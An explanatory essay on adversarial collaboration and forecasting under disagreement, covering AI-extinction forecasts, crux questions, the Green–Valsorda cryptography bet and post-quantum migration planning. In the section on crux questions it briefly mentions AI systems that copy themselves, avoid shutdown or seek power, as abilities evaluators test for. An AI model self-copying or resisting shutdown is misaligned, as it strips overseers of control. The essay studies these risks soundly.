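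Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of the best into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then wrote four more-detailed questions that took about an hour each.

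| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Only one gave a reason that sounds learned in debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised a forecast to correct a typing error.

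### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. They found moderate evidence against this, since the participants had put in many hours and could summarise the opposing case well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried view had left out the worried group's own first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

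The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning what will happen by then should bring their forecasts together, but the short-term questions explained little of the gap. The questions whose answers would most change each group's forecasts were also about different subjects. Sceptics wanted to see lethal technology or an AI system seeking power in practice, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems safe. Evidence that would change one group's mind would therefore often not change the other's.

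The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the longer term, and there was good evidence for this. Both thought that AI would very probably exceed humans at most economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included mass death and very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The apparent two-hundredfold disagreement was therefore partly about dates and what counts as a catastrophe.

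The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion didn't persuade either group to adopt the other's reference class. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader of the summary suggested that their position led them to do this, because someone who predicts a break with the historical record has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record.

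Experts who gave very different probabilities did not always disagree much about policy. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. Both forecasts were above these sceptics' action thresholds.

Risk Analysis published the project's results in its last issue of 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The journal version changed the subtitle from exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to exploring its "limits".

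### What a crux question is worth

The project's most reusable idea is to measure a crux by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change a person's forecast, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by their likelihood. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that the answer to a question is "yes" at 20%. A "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

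The two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one, and they do, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If they didn't, this person should change the forecast now instead of waiting for the answer. A "yes" would move the forecast by 18.8 points and a "no" by 4.7, so the expected movement is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points.

This question is easier to compare with one for someone whose forecast is 1% if we measure how much uncertainty each removes instead of how many points each moves the forecast. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. At 25% it is 0.811 bits. After the answer it would average 0.769 bits, so the question removes about 5% of the uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a sceptic at 1% who would go to 3.37% after a "yes",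 which has a 20% chance, and to 0.41% after a "no". That forecast would move by less than one point on average, but the answer would remove about 9% of the sceptic's much smaller uncertainty. At least half the people in each group had a question that would remove 5% to 10% or more of their uncertainty.

A dramatic event can be a poor crux. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the worried participant's forecast from 25% to 90%. If it doesn't happen, the forecast barely falls, and the expected movement is only 1.3 points. The project called such events red flags. A question about an event is useless to a forecaster whose estimate wouldn't change if it happened. In the example from *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's repository for the project's data and code, a forecaster who puts the risk at 3% would still say 3% after a deadly cyberattack.

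Both sides can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer together, so the project also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer would change the gap between two people's forecasts. In an invented example about AI and hacking, two experts disagree about the chance of a very damaging worm and propose running the trial from GovAI's scenario. The trial succeeds if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit with an AI model's help.

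| | Sceptic | Worried expert | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the worm, today | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Chance that the trial succeeds | 20% | 60% | |
| Chance of the worm if the trial succeeds | 17% | 30% | 13 points |
| Chance of the worm if the trial fails | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

Both experts are consistent, since each one's two later forecasts average out to their current forecast. An observer who gives the trial a 40% chance of success would expect the gap to shrink from 15 points to 7. Most of that expected narrowing comes from the possibility of failure, which would surprise the worried expert.

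The second row shows why this is a good test. If both experts gave the trial the same chance of success, the expected gap between their forecasts could not shrink, however much the result mattered to each of them. Each person's forecast is already the average of the forecasts they might hold after the trial, so if they agree on the odds, the average gap can only stay the same or grow. Opposing experts should therefore look for events that they consider important and to which they give different probabilities. If two people would both be worried by a dangerous discovery and both give it a 30% chance, they can watch for it, but they shouldn't expect it to settle their argument.

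The actual cruxes were far weaker than this invented one. The best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.48, about 5%. They had hoped for more, but noted that if a single question could largely close a gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Questions about the economy and many ordinary AI abilities, which people often argue over, were not strong cruxes. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

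Even the best questions were hard to word clearly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary could not tell whether one test for self-copying required an AI that could break into secure computing clusters or only an AI whose copies restart one another. The reader thought breaking in would be much harder.

### Narrow questions about biological attacks

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) covers the danger that AI might help someone cause an epidemic. For this study, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, without trying to bring opposing camps together. It asked them for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change under particular conditions.

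The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Most experts didn't expect AI to reach that score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

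This made the answers useful almost at once. An expert who had estimated 1.5% under that condition had said in advance what the result would mean, which is the third step of an adversarial collaboration, so nobody had to argue afterwards about whether the test was relevant. The survey didn't show whether the estimates were right, and a fivefold rise in such a small probability is hard to check against events. Experts may also say a result would change their minds and then find fault with it when it arrives.

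### Whether narrow questions hide the disagreement

People can agree on the answer to a precise question because it leaves out the part they disagree about. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's next few years but disagreed about extinction. GovAI's survey on worms had a similar problem, since the two groups agreed on how much elite exploits would raise the risk but not on who would release a worm.

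Collaborators can also end up choosing easy tests. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises. The experiment may concern a side issue, and some theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything, so their supporters lose little if the prediction fails.

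But broad questions can hide disagreement too. The sceptics' estimate of 30% over a thousand years is close to the worried group's 40%, but the worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The two groups would give very different advice to someone deciding what to do in the next ten years.

It helps to ask experts for both the overall probability of an attack and the probability of each step, then see where they disagree. If two experts agree on every step but differ on the total, they have missed a step, or at least one of them didn't get the total by multiplying the steps. Experts who agree on the total but not on the steps will probably disagree about which safeguard to buy.

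### The bet between Green and Valsorda

On 11 April 2026, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) announced a bet with fellow cryptographer Matthew Green on which of two methods for agreeing on a secret key would break first. X25519 relies on an elliptic curve, so a CRQC would break it. ML-KEM-768, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain distances in these grids seem to be very hard for any computer to work out.

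Valsorda expects quantum computers to break X25519 first. Green expects mathematicians to break ML-KEM-768 first, through lattice cryptanalysis. Valsorda had become much more worried about quantum computers only that spring, after Google and Oratomic published lower estimates of how large a quantum computer an attack would need.

These are the terms, as daily.dev and others summarise them:

- **Main wager.** The deadline is 31 December 2040. The loser gives $5,000 to a charity that the winner picks. If neither scheme has broken by then, nobody pays.
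- **Second wager.** A further $1,000 depends on whether ML-KEM-768 falls below 128-bit security, meaning that an attack would take fewer than about 2^128 operations. Green wins if it does.
- **Moral win.** Valsorda buys Green a round of drinks if cryptographers no longer consider ML-KEM-512, a smaller version, secure for new uses.
- **Exclusions.** Bugs in software don't count. Neither do side channels, which are clues that a device leaks while it works, such as how long a calculation takes.
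- **Arbiters.** The terms define a break in detail and name in advance the people who will judge the evidence.

Anyone can join with a side bet. In *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, Joseph Hall describes putting $1,000 on Valsorda's side of the main wager and $500 on the second.

This claim is far better specified than most of the warnings in these disputes, but because nobody pays if neither scheme breaks, the bet is only about which would break first. Suppose two people each give X25519 a 2% chance of breaking by 2040. If one gives ML-KEM-768 a 3% chance and the other gives it 1%, the first should side with Green and the second with Valsorda, although they agree exactly about quantum computers. Someone who gives X25519 a 60% chance of breaking would also side with Valsorda. The bet therefore doesn't reveal how likely either man thinks a CRQC is, which an organisation planning its migration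 would want to know.

An agreed test may also never produce an answer. A reader of figsoda's discussion thread *A bet on whether ML-KEM-768 or X25519 will break first* guessed that one scheme had a 15% chance of breaking and the other 30%, which leaves about a 60% chance that neither breaks and no money changes hands.

Another reader objected that the bet leaves out the practical question by excluding software bugs. Many engineers want to use both schemes together, so that an attacker has to defeat both, mainly because post-quantum software is new and may contain mistakes. Valsorda and Green could settle their bet without learning whether that is wise. But if software bugs counted, a programming mistake could decide a bet about mathematics and quantum computers, so one bet probably couldn't have covered both questions.

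### An attack that neither side bet on

On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because of discoveries by AI companies. The agency did not say which schemes were affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

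Valsorda bases his inference on details of the advisory. It told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, and accepted RSA and one of those larger curves as a stopgap. It mentioned no progress in quantum hardware, which suggests an attack that runs on ordinary computers. A separate government statement said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread" threat, which Valsorda takes to mean that an attack may be barely practical and very expensive for now.

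*The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), by the security consultancy Latacora, reached the same conclusion but cites Valsorda, so the two opinions are not independent. *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the AI companies had not named the algorithms by 6 December, so Valsorda's reading of the advisory is plausible but unconfirmed.

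If it is right, Valsorda might win the bet for a reason he didn't expect. He thought a quantum computer would break X25519, but the threat seems to have come from mathematics. Green had expected mathematical trouble too, but for the other scheme. It isn't clear that the win would count. Hall describes the main wager as requiring a practical break of X25519 by Shor's algorithm, so an attack by an ordinary computer wouldn't settle it. In daily.dev's summary, the bet depends only on which scheme breaks first, so such an attack could end it fourteen years early.

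The same week, Anthropic published a faster quantum method for solving some lattice problems. Latacora says the speed-up appears only on problems much larger than those ML-KEM uses, and Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical. He finds it somewhat reassuring because it suggests that AI companies have also been attacking lattices and that this is the best they have found.

Agreeing in advance on what each result would mean works only for results people have thought of. Green and Valsorda had apparently considered quantum attacks on elliptic curves and mathematical attacks on lattices. Two experts writing a similar agreement could add a line saying what happens if an event they named occurs for a reason they didn't expect.

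### Help from AI, and the missing evidence on accuracy

Adversarial collaborations are rare because they take so much work. If the median participant's hours were typical, participants spent about 1,200 hours on the 2023 project. AI may reduce that work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, including Tetlock, who also worked on the 2023 project, used AI to help with a dispute in psychology about whether members of minorities stand out to observers. This is one case, in a field where researchers can run an experiment quickly, so it is weak evidence about disputes over rare attacks.

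AI can also show what kind of disagreement people have. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse podcast interviews about AI risk, sorting each side's reasons into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. They traced the dispute over extinction mainly to beliefs about causes, particularly whether good design can keep a complex system under control or whether the system will develop behaviour that nobody planned. They found little disagreement about values, which is encouraging because experts can at least look for a test of a causal claim.

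An AI system could also draft the summary of each side's view and check that conditional forecasts average out correctly. It would be a mistake to leave the summaries entirely to the AI, though, because the experts would lose a way to find out whether they understand each other. When a sceptic writes a summary that the worried expert accepts, both learn that the sceptic has understood.

The larger gap in the evidence is whether collaborating with opponents makes people's forecasts better calibrated. The 2023 project described the disagreement much more clearly than the tournament had, and participants in other collaborations say their research improved, but neither result shows better calibration. Isch and colleagues relied on what researchers said about their own work and did not measure changes in belief. Most of the 2023 project's short-term questions won't resolve until 2030, and the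 tournament gives little reason to expect that accurate forecasts on those questions will show who is right about 2100.

Security would be a good field for testing whether this kind of collaboration makes experts' forecasts more accurate. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of experts who disagree either to work through the four steps together or to spend the same amount of time reading alone. Both groups would then forecast a hundred questions that resolve within a year, such as which software flaws attackers will exploit and how large the biggest DDoS attack will be. Researchers could then compare the two groups' Brier scores.

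## Decide what to do before the dispute is settled

Green and Valsorda's bet may run until 2040, but most organisations have to choose their encryption long before then. They can often choose without knowing who is right, because people who disagree about a threat may still recommend the same step. Schneier, for example, backed Google's 2029 deadline while doubting that a useful quantum computer would exist by then.

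The NSA's December advisory led to a similar agreement. Valsorda read it as a warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already named RSA and a larger curve, so he would expect the advisory to name them with or without a new attack. But he added that "we don't need to settle that to know what to do", and recommended speeding up the planned migration and making sure that algorithms can change again without an outage.

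Experts who disagree about a threat can still agree on what to do when both forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold for acting, or when a step is useful even if the threat never arrives.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems that must keep data secret for a long time should migrate even sooner than others. Under Mosca's rule, an organisation should act now if the years its data must stay secret plus the years migration will take exceed the years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

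The years of secrecy count because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for ten years and its migration will take five. The clinic sends its last record under the old encryption in year 5, and that record must stay secret until year 15. If the machine arrives in year 12, an attacker who recorded the traffic can read everything the clinic sent between years 2 and 5 while those records must still be secret.

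Nobody knows when the machine will arrive, so the clinic needs an estimate of the chance that one arrives within 15 years. The experts in Mosca and Piani's survey put that at 51% to 70% on average. If one does arrive by then, some of the clinic's data will become readable too early. Harm is less likely, because someone must also have recorded the data and think it worth decrypting, and a machine that needs days for each key would probably be used on governments and banks first.

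The figure also overstates how much finishing sooner would help. If the chance rises steadily between the survey's 10-year and 15-year figures, finishing in two years instead of five lowers the chance to about 37% to 57%. A clinic that finished today would still face a 28% to 49% chance, because attackers may already have last week's records. Finishing sooner can therefore lower the chance by at most about 22 percentage points, though it also reduces the amount of data exposed.

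For a login code that expires in ten minutes, only the five years of migration count, because a recorded code is worthless by the time anyone can decrypt it. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* gives an upper average of about 14% for five years. An organisation that could migrate in two years might reasonably start later.

Digital signatures usually belong with the login code, since a forger needs a working machine when forging the signature. Equipment with a fixed key is the exception. If a car accepts any software update signed with a key that nobody can change, that key has to stay secure for the rest of the car's life.

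The rule applies to any kind of attack. If Valsorda has read the NSA advisory correctly, 256-bit elliptic curves could have far less time left than in any quantum forecast.

### Valsorda's question

Valsorda's April 2026 essay argues for urgency without estimating when a CRQC will arrive. He admits that he doesn't understand all the physics in the papers that changed his mind. But his job is to judge risks for the people who use his software, and he thinks nobody outside the field can reasonably overrule the specialists by putting the chance of a CRQC by 2030 below 1%. Users want much better than even odds of being secure, so he concludes that engineers must start now.

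The claim about 1% is fairly strong, at least over ten years. Six of the 26 experts in the survey put the chance at more than 70%. Even if the other 20 had said zero, the average would be at least 16%, so a reader would have to give the survey less than a sixteenth of the weight to get below 1%. The case for 2030 is weaker, because Gidney didn't expect a large enough machine by then and Green also doubts such early dates.

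The step from "nobody can rule it out" to "act" is weaker. Nobody can rule out that the new encryption will fail either, so the same standard would forbid switching to it. The engineers have to compare the two risks and the cost of moving. Valsorda makes some of this comparison in a footnote, noting that lattice methods are older now than elliptic curves were when first deployed, and that the NSA has approved the new standards for top-secret data.

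One update that adds post-quantum encryption to a widely used library can protect millions of people, so its cost is tiny compared with the possible loss. For a small factory that would have to replace its machines to get the same protection, the threat would have to be much more likely to justify the switch.

### The costs of moving quickly

Valsorda acknowledges that moving quickly has drawbacks. He spent months on a draft advising engineers to take their time with signatures, because the new ones are much larger and existing systems assume small ones, but he abandoned it because finishing by 2029 leaves no time to redesign those systems. Some useful tools, such as signatures that several people must produce jointly, may have no practical replacement. While old and new methods coexist, an attacker may also be able to trick two computers into using the old one.

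*Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by the venture-capital firm a16z crypto, argues that people often overstate how soon a CRQC will arrive and overlook the costs and risks of migrating too early. The firm invests in blockchain companies, which would find migration especially difficult. But the paper agrees that post-quantum *encryption* needs to be deployed immediately, because attackers are already recording data to decrypt later. It disagrees with Valsorda mostly about signatures.

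The chance that the new schemes will fail rose slightly on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published its quantum attack on some lattice problems. A group of cryptographers whom the company had briefed reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group agrees the attack doesn't threaten the current standards in practice, but expects improvements soon and doesn't know whether they will matter. It still recommends migrating, because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources.

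CIRG also recommends hybrids, which use two schemes together. If the old scheme has a 30% chance of failing and the new one a 3% chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.9%. But some causes would break both schemes. Anthropic's lattice attack needs a large quantum computer, which would already have broken the elliptic-curve half of the usual hybrid. Protecting against that attack would require two post-quantum schemes based on different mathematics.

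Valsorda thinks hybrids were a sensible hedge for key exchange, where they are fairly easy to add. He would skip them for signatures, because engineers would lose time working out how to handle the combined keys. CIRG makes no exception for signatures. The usual hybrid would help if mathematicians broke the lattice scheme with ordinary computers before a CRQC existed, so the choice depends on how likely that is and how long the extra work would take.

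### 2029 and 2035

Google plans to finish its migration in 2029. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes the US standards agency's final timetable, which allows RSA and elliptic curves until the end of 2035. From the end of 2030 they will be "deprecated", meaning people may still use them but accept some risk. US federal agencies have earlier targets of 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures.

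Many people had assumed that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) would exist by about 2035, according to APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026). Finishing the migration to post-quantum cryptography in the year a CRQC arrives is soon enough for most signatures but too late for long-term secrets. A message sent in 2034 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody can decrypt it before 2044. A 2035 deadline therefore protects such messages only if a CRQC arrives much later than assumed, or if organisations change their key exchange years before the deadline.

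Google chose 2029 because hardware and error correction had improved and estimates of how large a machine the attack needs had fallen. It announced the date in March 2026, so it is also assuming that it can finish in less than four years. That looks realistic for key exchange. Signatures are harder, and Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that products supporting the new signatures lag behind.

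Hardware may take longer still. According to an article that Schneier discusses in *You Can't Rush Post-Quantum-Computing Cryptography Standards*, vendors generally need four to six years after a new standard to develop a chip. NIST published its main post-quantum standards in August 2024, so chips that support them would be ready around 2028 to 2030. NIST deprecated an older method, SHA-1, in 2011 and recommends phasing it out completely by 2030, 19 years later (Google, 2024). Valsorda says this migration will be far more disruptive than replacing SHA-1 was.

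Both dates are targets for finishing the migration, not forecasts of when the machine will arrive. Someone who expects no machine before 2040 can support the 2029 target because large migrations usually run late, and one planned for 2029 could slip by four years and still finish before 2035.

Target dates for adopting post-quantum cryptography are still changing. In early December, after the government warnings about AI-driven attacks on cryptography, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic all brought their dates forward (Irei, 2026, *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised a "measured approach" for most others (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

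### An order for the choices

Begin with steps that pay under every forecast. Google recommends three that help whether or not a CRQC ever exists:

- listing where the organisation uses encryption;
- practising the replacement of keys, as it would practise restoring backups;
- writing software so that programmers can change the encryption in one place instead of hundreds.

These steps also help after a key is stolen or a flaw is found in an ordinary product, and when switching away from post-quantum schemes. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's post, objected that pushing only post-quantum methods is the opposite of agility, because researchers may yet break them.

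Steps that the organisation can undo come next. It can switch on hybrid key exchange for some connections and switch it off if something breaks, since each connection uses fresh keys. It can also sign a two-year contract instead of a ten-year one, so that a bad choice binds it for less time. But a key built into a device is hard to change. Waiting can also be irreversible, because no later upgrade protects messages that an attacker has already recorded.

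The two sides can agree on a sign that will trigger expensive steps that would be hard to reverse. They should write down what has to happen, who will confirm it, who will act and where the money will come from. The sign has to appear early enough to leave time for the work. Gutmann and Neuhaus's factoring test, for example, might give about four years' warning, which is enough for an organisation that needs two years to migrate but not for one that needs five. An organisation can therefore wait longer if it has already listed its systems and made its encryption replaceable. No trigger works for long-lived secrets, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

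Everything else can wait. Waiting is close to the "fix on failure" approach to Y2K, and it suits systems that are cheap to replace and hold nothing of lasting value. It also suits the ciphers that Shor's algorithm doesn't break. Valsorda warns that needlessly lengthening their keys could slow more important upgrades.

### One hospital and two forecasts

Suppose one expert tells a hospital there is a 2% chance that someone will break its current encryption in time to harm it, and another says 30%. For simplicity, the same forecast applies to every step. All the figures are invented.

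| Step | Cost | Loss prevented if the attack comes | Worth doing above | At 2% | At 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List its encryption and require replaceable encryption in new contracts | $100,000 | Not needed, since it saves $120,000 in ordinary outages | 0% | Do it | Do it |
| Turn on hybrid key exchange for patient records | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% | Do it | Do it |
| Replace signature systems now instead of at the next upgrade | $600,000 | $4 million | 15% | Wait | Do it |
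| Scrap medical devices that can't change their encryption | $8 million | $10 million | 80% | Wait | Wait |

The forecasts differ fifteenfold, but they lead to different advice on only one of the four steps. Averaging them doesn't settle whether to take that step, because the result depends on the method. The mean of the two forecasts is 16%, just above the threshold, while averaging their log-odds gives about 9%, below it.

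Using a trigger works better. Suppose the hospital replaces the signature systems only when an agreed sign appears. The sign gives enough warning 80% of the time if the attack is coming, but also appears 10% of the time if it isn't.

By the worried expert's forecast, replacing the systems only if the sign appears means replacing them 31% of the time, at an average cost of $186,000. This prevents $960,000 of expected loss, for a net gain of $774,000, compared with $600,000 for replacing them now. By the sceptic's forecast, waiting for the sign loses about $4,000 on average, while replacing the systems now loses $520,000. The worried expert should therefore prefer to wait for the sign, and the sceptic has little reason to object.

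This result depends on how reliable the warning sign is. If it had less than about a 63% chance of appearing in time, the worried expert should insist on acting now, and the disagreement would matter again.

### How this goes wrong

Not every small probability of disaster justifies a precaution. If a hospital faces forty unrelated dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 33%. The hospital can't dismiss all forty or afford to prevent them all, so it should rank precautions by how much expected loss each prevents per dollar. Loss estimates need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. If a vendor persuades the hospital that forged signatures would cost $400 million instead of $4 million, the threshold for replacing everything now falls from 15% to 0.15%, and even the sceptic's 2% seems to justify it.

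Ignoring competing threats is a harder mistake to notice, because a precaution can pass its own threshold and still be a poor use of the money. Suppose the hospital could spend the same $600,000 on better backups. It faces a 5% yearly chance of a ransomware attack that would cost $4 million, and the backups would halve the damage, saving about $1 million on average over ten years. The signature systems would save $1.2 million by the worried expert's forecast and $80,000 by the sceptic's. If the hospital can afford only one, it should probably buy the backups, which would save about $200,000 less than the signature systems if the worried expert is right but about $920,000 more if the sceptic is. Staff time is limited too, and the same few engineers may have to do both jobs.

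Triggers can also come too late. A hospital that waits for someone to announce a working CRQC will act only after the danger begins, and a government that built one in secret would not announce it. A trigger based only on qubits would also not have been set off by the NSA advisory in December 2026, because the new danger came from AI systems doing mathematics. It is safer to add a broader sign, such as a national security agency telling organisations like this one to hurry, and a date on which the hospital will review the decision even if nothing has happened.
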